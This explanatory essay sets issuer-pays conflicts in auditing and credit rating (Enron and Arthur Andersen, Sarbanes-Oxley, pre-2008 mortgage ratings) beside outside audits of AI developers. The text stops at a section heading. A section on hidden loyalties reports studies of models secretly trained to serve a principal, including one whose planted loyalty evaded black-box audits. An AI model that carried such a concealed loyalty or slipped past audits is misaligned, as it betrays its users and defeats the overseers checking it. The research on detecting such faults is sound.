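# Issuer-pays conflicts in financial auditing and credit rating, and what they warn about AI auditors paid or chosen by developers

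## How an auditor can depend on the party it audits

In an issuer-pays arrangement, the party being judged pays for the judgement. The name comes from the bond market, where a company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it. Company audits are similar, since a firm hires the accountants who check its books. Critics blame the arrangement for part of what went wrong at the energy company Enron and in the ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The same concern now applies to outside bodies that examine developers, the companies that train and release AI models. California and dozens of countries want to make such examinations mandatory, while their lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

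### Audits, ratings and who pays for them

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Shareholders and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. The United States made audits compulsory for public companies in response to the stock market crash of 1929, according to *Accounting's Big Lie*, a critical history by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The Supreme Court has since described the auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes the public "total independence from the client at all times". However, the client chooses the auditor, pays it and can dismiss it.

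A credit rating is an agency's opinion, usually a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors use it to decide whether to buy a bond and what interest to demand.

AI audits are newer and less settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines one as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The people who would rely on such an audit include users, investors, insurers and policymakers. Much of the evidence they would want is confidential, often for good reason, so someone has to examine it on their behalf. An AI auditor is any outside body that does this, whether it calls itself an auditor, an evaluator or an assessor.

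The audited party usually pays for the audit because shareholders have an incentive to free-ride, that is, to wait for others to pay. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and would be worth $1,000 to each of 10,000 shareholders. Together they would gain $10 million, so the audit is worth having. But anyone can read the report once it is public, so each shareholder does best to let the others pay. An auditor could charge readers and keep the report from everyone else, but then the public couldn't use it.

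The company does not have this difficulty, because it is a single buyer, already holds the records, and gains when investors believe its accounts. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, describe managers as buyers of credibility, since a costly audit by a respected firm can signal to investors that management is honest. This is the strongest argument for issuer-pays, but it holds only while companies want an auditor that investors trust.

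Brundage and colleagues report that AI auditors currently get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. They list other possible sources, including insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund and an industry-wide levy, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

### Four channels of influence

Money is the most visible way for an audited party to influence its auditor. Large companies can pay their audit firms tens of millions of dollars a year, and many buy other services from the same firm. An auditor may therefore be seeking more business from managers it should be willing to displease.

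Selection is the audited party's power to choose the auditor, approve its staff and decide whether to rehire it. This power affects individual auditors' careers. Robert Conway, a former audit partner quoted by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), wrote that a partner's main source of job security is his or her list of clients. In 2014, partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers advised a Silicon Valley auditor who hoped for promotion to build relationships "where the client would never want to leave".

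The client usually both picks and pays the auditor, but a reform could change one without the other. A central fund could pay an auditor the client picks, or a regulator could pick an auditor the client pays. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design AI audits, finds significant benefits in either change. The distinction matters especially for AI auditors, because an auditor that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to invite it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. He imagines an evaluator who worries that he won't be invited back if he writes anything short of a glowing review.

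Access means what the auditor is allowed to see, test and ask. A developer can limit it without forbidding anything. In 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated a hack by AI agents that had left behind about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). METR used AI to read the transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI, the developer under investigation, to raise METR's usage limit, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. OpenAI agreed each time, but if it had been slow to answer, the investigators would have read less.

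The fourth channel is control over publication. A developer may have the right to redact the auditor's report before the public sees it, or it may bind the auditor with a nondisclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. Some redactions protect trade secrets or keep dangerous details out of circulation, but an outside reader cannot tell these from redactions that spare the developer embarrassment. A partial remedy is to let a third party review the redactions, as when METR read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

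### DeAngelo's account of independence

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo worked out the economics of this dependence in two papers of 1981. In the better known of them, *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), she defined audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. In symbols,

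*Q* = *d* × *r*

where *d* is the chance that the auditor discovers a breach and *r* is the chance that it reports a breach it has discovered. An auditor that finds 90% of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 45%. So does an auditor that finds half and reports 90%. Someone reading a favourable report cannot see which kind of auditor wrote it, although the cures are quite different: better skills and access raise *d*, while independence raises *r*.

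The prospect of future profit lowers *r*. The first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the business and its records work. In later years, the same auditor can do the job more cheaply than any newcomer, so it can charge somewhat more than its costs without losing the client to a rival. Competing firms foresee these profits and bid for them by offering the first audit below cost, a practice known as low-balling. The winner can recover its initial loss only by keeping the client, which gives the client bargaining power because it can leave before the auditor earns the later profits.

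The choice facing an auditor that has found a problem can then be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that reporting costs it the client, *V* the future profit it expects from that client, *q* the chance that silence later comes to light, and *L* the loss it would then suffer through lawsuits, penalties and departing clients. An auditor that cares only about money stays silent when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*

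Suppose, as an illustration, that an auditor who reports a problem has an 80% chance of being dismissed by a client worth 30 million dollars in future profit. The expected cost of reporting is then 24 million. If staying silent carries a 5% chance of exposure and exposure would cost the auditor 200 million, the expected cost of silence is 10 million. Silence therefore costs 14 million less on average, even though the possible loss is more than six times the profit at stake. Reporting would cost less only if the chance of exposure rose above 12% or the client's value fell below 12.5 million.

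DeAngelo's argument about size concerns *L*. An auditor caught covering for one client may lose others, because they were paying for a trusted name. She called the future profits from those clients a "collateral bond", a deposit that the auditor forfeits if it is caught. In the example, with the chance of exposure still at 5%, reporting becomes the better choice once the loss passes 480 million dollars, the future profit from sixteen other clients of the same value. A firm with five hundred clients has that much business to lose, unlike a firm with five. She concluded that larger firms should be more independent.

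Simunic and Stein thought DeAngelo's argument too mechanical. They objected that nobody had shown by 1986 that auditing has a significant learning curve, and that the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach was very vague. The second objection seems right. A firm with a lot to lose has a strong reason to report what it finds, but it may still find little. Later evidence gives DeAngelo more support on the first point. The trade publication CPA Practice Advisor describes a study of 21,855 company-years between 2000 and 2013, which concluded that an economic bond between the four largest audit firms and their clients tends to strengthen as the relationship lengthens.

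A client can also matter a lot to the local office that audits it, even if it hardly matters to the audit firm as a whole. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, pointed out that local offices sign the contracts, run the audits and issue the reports. Measured by clients' sales, no single client made up as much as 0.2% of the business of any of the five largest American firms, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's business.

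Using accounts for 1996, they tested whether offices were lenient towards their biggest clients and found the reverse. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, an office's most important clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" warning, which expresses substantial doubt that a company can survive another year. Fear of lawsuits and reputational damage appeared to outweigh fear of losing the fee. Francis, whose professorship was named after the audit firm KPMG, sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, which was then considering a ban on selling consulting services to audit clients. The finding is evidence against the simple claim that dependence makes auditors lenient. But the comparison relies on auditors reporting objectively on their smaller clients, so it would not reveal leniency towards all clients.

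An auditor can also be biased without making the calculation that the inequality describes. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School, in a statement to regulators that POGO quotes, argued that even the most honest auditors can be unintentionally biased, because accounting often calls for judgement and because they work closely with their clients. Such an auditor finds the client's explanation convincing without ever weighing dismissal against exposure. Heavier penalties would do less to correct this bias than to deter deliberate cheating.

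DeAngelo's reasoning offers little reassurance about AI auditors. For a non-profit evaluator, *V* is mostly future access rather than profit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that would jeopardise their cooperative terms with developers. The bond is also small. Only a handful of developers build the most capable models, so an evaluator cannot spread its dependence over hundreds of clients, and METR had between 21 and 50 staff by their estimate. An evaluator has a reputation to protect among governments, funders and other researchers. But developers may not value a reputation for severity when they choose an evaluator, in which case a harsh report could lose the evaluator more than one client.

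### Hidden loyalties

The problem is worse when someone put the fault in the model on purpose. A hidden loyalty is a concealed tendency, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group against the interests of its users or the public. Researchers mostly use the term "secret loyalty", and they call the person or group the principal. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, and nobody has disclosed the loyalty to the model's operators, auditors or users.

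*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes a secret loyalty from general ideological bias, which ordinary testing can detect fairly easily, and from a basic backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a set trigger phrase. The most sophisticated loyal model would need no trigger and would look for chances to help its principal in any situation. Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate case in a deployed model. The nearest thing came in July 2025, when users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that xAI called the behaviour unintended.

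*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay of May 2026, puts company leaders and state actors at the top of its list of those who could plant a secret loyalty in an AI. Senior executives and technical leads can access the training systems directly and bypass the monitoring that constrains other staff. They would also choose an outside auditor, agree what it may see, and read its report before publication. Financial auditors face a similar problem when the managers they deal with have falsified the books, but the people who hire an AI auditor may have designed the secret loyalty specifically to survive an audit.

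What an auditor can find depends heavily on the access the developer gives it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes small open models trained to encourage users towards extreme acts that favoured one politician, but only when a user already showed suitable extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition. Auditors who could only put prompts to the models detected nothing with any of five standard techniques, even when they knew the condition. Some techniques began to work once the auditors knew the politician's name, but none succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did pick out the planted examples, though less precisely when the researchers had diluted them with harmless text. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman recount a similar result at Anthropic,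 the developer of the Claude models, with a different kind of hidden objective. Three teams with access to the model and its training data found the objective, but a fourth team with only query access did not. Researchers planted the faults in both experiments, so the results cannot show how common such faults are. They do suggest that a developer with something to hide could offer generous query access at little risk if it withheld the training data.

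Auditors have an advantage because the list of plausible principals is short. The May 2026 essay puts the number of high-priority names at about 25, few enough to test one by one. But the test depends on who is on the list, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year may hesitate to include the chief executive who hired it.

Letting a government choose the auditor would not necessarily make the auditor independent. Dillingham and colleagues observe that the American agencies able to test models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which has both the means and a motive to obtain a model loyal to itself. Private evaluators also face political suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about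 AI. One proposal takes this mistrust as given and would have rival political factions each name members of a joint audit team. Each member would have a reason to look for hidden loyalties that served the other side, but would owe the position to their own side.

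## Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron for all of Enron's sixteen years. Enron started as a pipeline company and grew into an energy trader with large investments in other businesses. When it went bankrupt in December 2001, more than 4,000 employees lost their jobs and investors lost about $70 billion, according to the opening statement at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

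The fullest early account was *Report of Investigation*, usually called the Powers Report, by a committee of Enron's own board (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002). Herbert Winokur had sat on the board while it approved some of the deals, so he took no part in judging the board. An Andersen spokesman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, still complained that Enron's board had handpicked the authors and that their conclusions were "extremely self-serving". The complaint has some merit regarding Andersen, because the committee saw only some of the firm's working papers. But the report also harshly criticized the directors who commissioned it.

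### The partnerships

Much of what went wrong involved special purpose entities, separate businesses that a company sets up to hold particular assets or debts. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could keep such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets, and kept that money at risk. An entity with $100 million of assets therefore needed only $3 million from an outside owner.

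Enron did not always find even that much. In 1997 it wanted to buy out a California pension fund's stake in their $500 million joint venture, and needed a new partner to keep the venture's debts off its books. Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up a partnership called Chewco to take the fund's place. Enron and Kopper could not find an outside investor, so they financed the purchase almost entirely with debt. Enron left the venture's debts off its balance sheet anyway. Kopper and a friend later received more than $10 million on an investment of $125,000.

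Fastow himself managed two other partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, with the board's approval. LJM2 was the nominal outside investor in four entities called the Raptors, which Enron used to "hedge" its investments. In a normal hedge, a company pays an outsider to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. The Raptors had little to pay with except Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Minutes of a board committee recorded that the arrangement "does not transfer economic risk", but it let Enron report gains that cancelled its losses. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings.

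The scheme failed when Enron's stock and its investments lost value at the same time. In March 2001, Enron avoided a loss of more than $500 million by promising the Raptors another $800 million of its stock. William Powers, a law school dean who chaired the committee, testified to the U.S. Senate (*Senate Hearing 107-773*) that more than 70% of Enron's reported earnings over fifteen months "were not real".

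Powers and colleagues found that Andersen gave Enron extensive advice on how to structure these deals, and that it billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships on top of its audit fees. If Andersen had objected to the accounts, it would have been objecting to its own advice.

### The warnings inside Andersen

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. Fox News reported that they discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and his earnings from LJM. They also estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided that they could manage the risks. When the memo of the meeting became public, Andersen called it a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. One partner summarised the discussion in an e-mail. A week later, the partner in charge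 of the audit told Enron's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about the partnerships and would give the accounts a clean opinion. The Powers Report faults Andersen for not passing on its partners' reservations.

Carl Bass had been raising objections for longer. He worked in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* describes e-mails in which he challenged Enron's off-the-books entities, including the Raptors. He also questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a video-on-demand venture with Blockbuster. Enron executives complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's affairs. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note: "Client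 sees need to replace Carl".

Enron's power to choose who audited it thus extended beyond the audit team to a specialist whom Andersen employed to check that team's work. Enron only had to tell Andersen whom it found difficult, and did not need to dismiss the firm or threaten to.

Bass's objections did not protect him. In 2005 the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy filed a complaint against seven of Enron's former auditors, including Bass, and later revoked his licence. The Associated Press's *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* reported that the case was still in dispute nearly a decade after the collapse. A former accounting professor told the AP, in a passage carried by CBS News, that Bass deserved a medal.

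### Restatement, shredding and trial

On 16 October 2001, Enron announced a $544 million charge from its dealings with LJM2 and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. In November it restated its accounts back to 1997 because Chewco and an LJM1 entity had never met the conditions for staying off its books.

| Year | Profit first reported | Reduction in profit | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
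| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $628 million |

These corrections removed 19% of the profit that Enron first reported for the four years. They did not cover most of the false earnings from the Raptors.

Andersen had known about other errors for years. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that the firm had proposed $51 million in corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts. That was almost half of Enron's reported profit for 1997. Enron refused to make the corrections, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway, saying the sum was immaterial.

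As the losses emerged, Andersen employees began destroying documents. On 12 October, Nancy Temple, one of the firm's lawyers, emailed colleagues a reminder of the policy on discarding papers. She later testified that she knew litigation was possible but had not discussed it, according to the Northern Nevada Business Weekly. On 23 October, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had begun questioning Enron, the lead auditor, David Duncan, told his team to follow the policy. They shredded paper and deleted files until the SEC served a subpoena on 8 November. Andersen dismissed Duncan. Fox News reported that he told congressional investigators he had followed the advice of the firm's lawyers.

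The government prosecuted Andersen itself for persuading its employees to withhold or destroy evidence, and a jury convicted the firm in June 2002. According to *Significant Meaninglessness*, a legal analysis of the case, the judge had told jurors that an intent to "subvert, undermine, or impede" official fact-finding was enough. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). It held that the jury instructions allowed the conviction of people who honestly believed they were acting lawfully, and did not require a link between the shredding and any particular proceeding. The ruling came too late to save Andersen, which had given up auditing public companies in August 2002. It also did not address the quality of the Enron audits, which was not part of the charge.

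### Why Andersen's reputation did not prevent the failure

DeAngelo's theory holds that a large firm will resist any one client because it has so many others to lose. Berardino made much the same argument on television. He said that Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and that Enron was "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

His arithmetic was about right for 2000, when Enron paid $52 million. If Andersen was certain to lose Enron by objecting, and revenue is used as a proxy for profit, staying silent would have been profitable only if the chance of losing the whole firm as a result was below about 0.5%. If Enron had paid the $100 million a year that the partners hoped for, the threshold would have been 1%. A firm that weighed the loss of DeAngelo's bond against Enron's fees should have been strict with Enron.

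The partners had some reason to think ruin less likely than that, and they may have done so. In June 2001, Andersen paid a $7 million penalty to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Andersen stayed in business. An auditor judging by that case would have expected being caught to be expensive but survivable.

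The incentives were also different for the Houston office. Enron brought in a large part of the office's revenue and of Duncan's own business. If Enron left, he would bear much of the loss himself, whereas the damage from a scandal would fall on thousands of partners elsewhere. Reynolds and Francis had found that local offices were, on average, no more lenient towards their biggest clients, but that doesn't rule out exceptions. Gopal Krishnan (2005), in *Did Houston Clients of Arthur Andersen Recognize Publicly Available Bad News in a Timely Fashion?*, found that Andersen's Houston clients were slower to show bad news in their earnings than Houston companies with other large auditors.

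However, local incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because partners from outside Houston joined the February meeting and agreed to keep the client. Andersen also does not seem to have been unusually lax as a firm. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) compared how often large companies had to restate their accounts, and found that Andersen's clients did so about as often as those of its main competitors. This suggests that other firms faced similar pressures, and that it was partly luck that Enron was Andersen's client rather than a competitor's.

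DeAngelo was right that the bond existed. Many clients left Andersen in early 2002, many of them before the verdict. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell after the firm admitted the shredding, and fell more for clients of the Houston office. Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree (2008) later attributed much of that fall to unrelated news on the same days, so the size of the effect on share prices is uncertain. Andersen lost almost everything, and the risk of that loss had not made it report what it knew.

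### Corruption or unconscious bias

Andersen told Congress that it had made "honest errors" (Accountancy Age, *Andersen in second Enron probe*, 2001). It said that it had simply misapplied the 3% rule to one of the LJM1 deals, and that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. In its *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (Accountancy Age, 2002), the firm blamed Enron's directors for approving the partnerships and waiving the company's ethics rules. Deception by Enron could explain Chewco but not the Raptors, which Andersen had helped to design.

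Bad faith could explain the rest, and so could the unconscious bias that Max Bazerman had described to regulators. Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that this bias causes most bad audits.

In one experiment they described, participants read the same information about a fictional company that was up for sale. The researchers assigned each person to be the buyer, the seller, or an auditor working for one of them. They asked for a private estimate of the company's true value and promised to pay more for estimates closer to those of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors had no reason to aim high, yet their estimates averaged 30% more than those of the buyers' auditors, which suggests that the auditors believed their own biased figures.

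Another experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the largest American firms. Each read five short, ambiguous accounting cases and judged whether the company's treatment complied with accepted principles. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for an outside party doing business with it. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts. No money changed hands, and the relationship lasted only as long as the exercise.

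An earlier study, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), suggests that the bias enters as people read the evidence. Pairs of participants read the file of a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to negotiate a settlement. When they learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. This would explain why asking people to be fair at the end does so little good.

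These experiments leave out much of what is supposed to keep auditors honest, such as lawsuits, colleagues who review the file, and the risk of losing a licence. Ronald King (2002) found in an experimental game that people playing auditors trusted managers too much, but that this bias disappeared when they belonged to a group with strong norms of its own. Professional culture may therefore offer some protection. The experiments show that a conflict of interest can distort sincere judgements, but not how much it distorts real audits.

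*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) extended the argument by describing a gradual process it called "moral seduction". An auditor accepts one doubtful accounting treatment because it is minor, and the next because it resembles the last, so he rarely faces a single choice between honesty and fraud. Objecting in the fifth year would mean admitting that he was wrong in the first four. By then he may be defending accounts that he would have rejected at first sight, without having noticed his standards change. The paper also argues that accounting firms used their political influence to keep the conflict in place, by waiting out public anger and lobbying once attention had moved on.

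The Enron record partly fits this account. Bass, who did not depend on Enron for his living, judged its accounting more severely than the auditors who worked with Enron every day. The corrections Andersen waived in 1997 also look like the kind of early concession that makes later ones easier. But in the experiments, biased people believed what they reported, whereas Andersen's partners expressed worries to each other in February 2001 that they did not share with Enron's audit committee. Bias probably explains why Andersen approved the deals better than it explains the partners' later silence.

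Penalties work mainly against deliberate cheating, so if bias is the main problem, reform has to change whom the auditor depends on.

### The dispute over consulting fees

The $27 million for other work became the best-known number in the case because it exceeded the audit fee. In early 2001, the SEC had begun requiring companies to disclose both kinds of fee, so researchers could test whether auditors who also sell consulting are more lenient when they audit the accounts.

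Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) collected about 3,000 of these disclosures for *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*. They studied accruals, which record income or costs before any cash moves. Managers can use accruals to shift profit between years, so researchers estimate a normal level and treat the rest as a sign of manipulation. Companies for which non-audit work made up a larger share of the fees they paid their auditors had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, another common sign of managed earnings.

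Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) challenged this in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* Accruals also vary with a company's performance, and when the three researchers adjusted for that, the evidence that consulting led auditors to tolerate inflated profits disappeared. They also found no reliable link between consulting and meeting forecasts. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) used a more direct measure, the going-concern warning. Among more than 1,000 companies in financial distress, those that bought more consulting were no less likely to receive one. DeFond and his colleagues, like Reynolds and Francis, attributed this to auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation.

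William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) studied restatements, where the accounts were known to have been wrong. They found no consistent link between restatements and auditors' fees for designing information systems or for internal audit, two services that critics had particularly wanted to ban. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated less often, perhaps because the auditor learned useful information from the tax work. However, restatements were more common among companies that paid their auditor more for unspecified services.

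On balance, the evidence does not show that consulting generally corrupted audits, but it is only limited evidence that consulting was harmless. Companies choose how much consulting to buy, and those that buy a lot differ from the rest in ways that researchers cannot fully measure. Studies of averages are also poorly suited to detecting rare disasters, since Enron would count as one company among thousands. Finally, the studies compare clients that buy more consulting with clients that buy less, but all of these clients chose and paid their auditors, so the comparison would miss any bias caused by the audit fee alone.

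### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act moved the power to hire the auditor from managers to the audit committee, whose members must be independent directors. The committee also sets the auditor's pay and supervises the audit. The Act banned audit firms from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems, valuations and internal audit. Firms can still sell these clients tax advice if the committee approves it in advance.

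The Act also ended the profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Section 404 of the Act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, which are the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. It also requires the auditor to give its own opinion on those controls.

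PCAOB inspection seems to have improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) uses this difference to compare auditors who were subject to inspection with auditors who were not, all of them auditing foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors subject to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Clients paid both groups, so a credible outside check can improve audits even when the issuer pays.

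The new power of audit committees is harder to assess. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright (2010) interviewed 30 experienced auditors, who described committees as more active and better informed than before the Act. But several said that management still drove decisions to appoint or dismiss the auditor. Enron had an audit committee, and Powers and colleagues judged its reviews of the LJM deals too brief and superficial. Directors on an audit committee are less likely than a finance chief to be hiding a fraud, but they may also prefer not to learn of one.

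Companies still pay their own auditors, but Congress funded the regulator differently. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies, about $280 million of the $306 million it was due to collect in 2026, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), an association that represents audit firms. A company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold its share. Congress could have financed audits the same way, but left them as a private contract between company and auditor.

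### The 2026 proposals to relax the rules

Parts of this settlement are now under review. The PCAOB narrowly avoided abolition in July 2025, when the Senate dropped the proposal from a tax bill, according to The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants. The PCAOB's budget for 2026 fell by 9.4%.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies from the auditor's opinion on internal controls. King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the proposal would raise the market value at which the strictest requirements apply from $700 million to $2 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that about 80% of listed companies would not need the opinion, though many small ones were already exempt. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards*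 (2026) notes that all companies would still need an audit of their accounts, and managers would still have to report on their own controls. Investors in the exempt companies would rely on management's report on the controls, without an auditor's opinion.

The rules on auditor independence may change as well. The SEC and the PCAOB each have their own, and the PCAOB adopted some of its rules from the accounting profession in 2003 as a temporary measure. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in May that the PCAOB does not need separate rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). By July he planned to first update the SEC's guidance, then bring the PCAOB's rules into line, and then perhaps revise the SEC's own rules, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026).

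SEC Chief Accountant Hohl denies that he wants to weaken auditor independence, but he argues that the rules can leave a large multinational with almost no choice of auditor (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). Only a few firms can audit such a company, and some of these may be disqualified because they already sell it consulting or have a business relationship with it. He also says the old rules did not anticipate private equity firms buying stakes in accounting firms or the spread of AI.

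His concern about choice is reasonable, but abolishing the PCAOB's rules is unlikely to make auditors more independent. Where the PCAOB's and SEC's rules differ, an auditor must follow the stricter one, according to PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards (Amended)*. Removing the PCAOB's rules would therefore leave the requirements unchanged or loosen them, unless the SEC tightened its own.

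The Dig's *Auditor independence*, a newsletter article by a former auditor, argues that the review helps the largest firms, which it says want to sell more tax services to audit clients. It notes that Hohl and the PCAOB's chairman are both retired partners of one of those firms, EY. It also points to the firms' alliances with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose AI tools they use in audits and market to other clients. An audit firm generally may not have a direct business relationship with a company it audits, so these alliances could limit which firms can audit the AI developers' accounts when the developers go public.

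The SEC has not proposed a change to its own independence rules and will not do so before 2027. The PCAOB is closer to acting. In its November 2026 agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, it asks whether the temporary standards of 2003 are still necessary, and its staff are drafting a proposal for the first quarter of 2027.

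## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of mortgage securities, and soon had to withdraw many of them. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the U.S. Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites estimates that Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue about 98% of all credit ratings. All three charge issuers for ratings. For a mortgage security, the customer was in practice the investment bank that put the deal together, and the bank also chose which agencies would rate it.

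### From mortgages to AAA securities

A residential mortgage-backed security gives its owner a claim on the payments that homeowners make on a large pool of loans. The bank that assembles the pool divides these claims into ranked tranches. Investors in the top tranche receive their money first, and those in the bottom tranche receive whatever is left. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), from a subcommittee hearing on credit rating agencies, calls this order a "waterfall".

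Suppose a pool holds $100 million of mortgages, and the bank divides it into a top tranche of $80 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a bottom tranche of $5 million. If homeowners fail to repay $4 million, the bottom tranche absorbs the whole loss. If they fail to repay $12 million, the bottom tranche is worthless and the middle one loses $7 million, but investors in the top tranche are still repaid in full. Those investors lose money only if losses exceed $20 million. A pool of risky loans can therefore produce a safe security if the tranches below it are thick enough, and the rating agencies had to judge how thick they needed to be.

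AAA is the top grade. Levin noted that the expected loss on AAA investments had historically been less than 0.05%, compared with less than 1% for BBB. BBB is near the bottom of the range called "investment grade", and anything rated below that range is called "junk".

Banks then repeated the process by pooling tranches from many mortgage pools, often the BBB ones, into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and dividing that into new tranches. Agencies rated many of these AAA, even when the CDO contained nothing rated above BBB. This can be sound if the underlying tranches fail at different times and for different reasons. Suppose a CDO holds 100 tranches, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. If all 100 survive or fail together, it is one in 20.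 The rating therefore depended heavily on the correlation the agency assumed, and agencies had little data on how the newer kinds of mortgage would behave in a downturn.

### Why banks needed the rating, and how they got it

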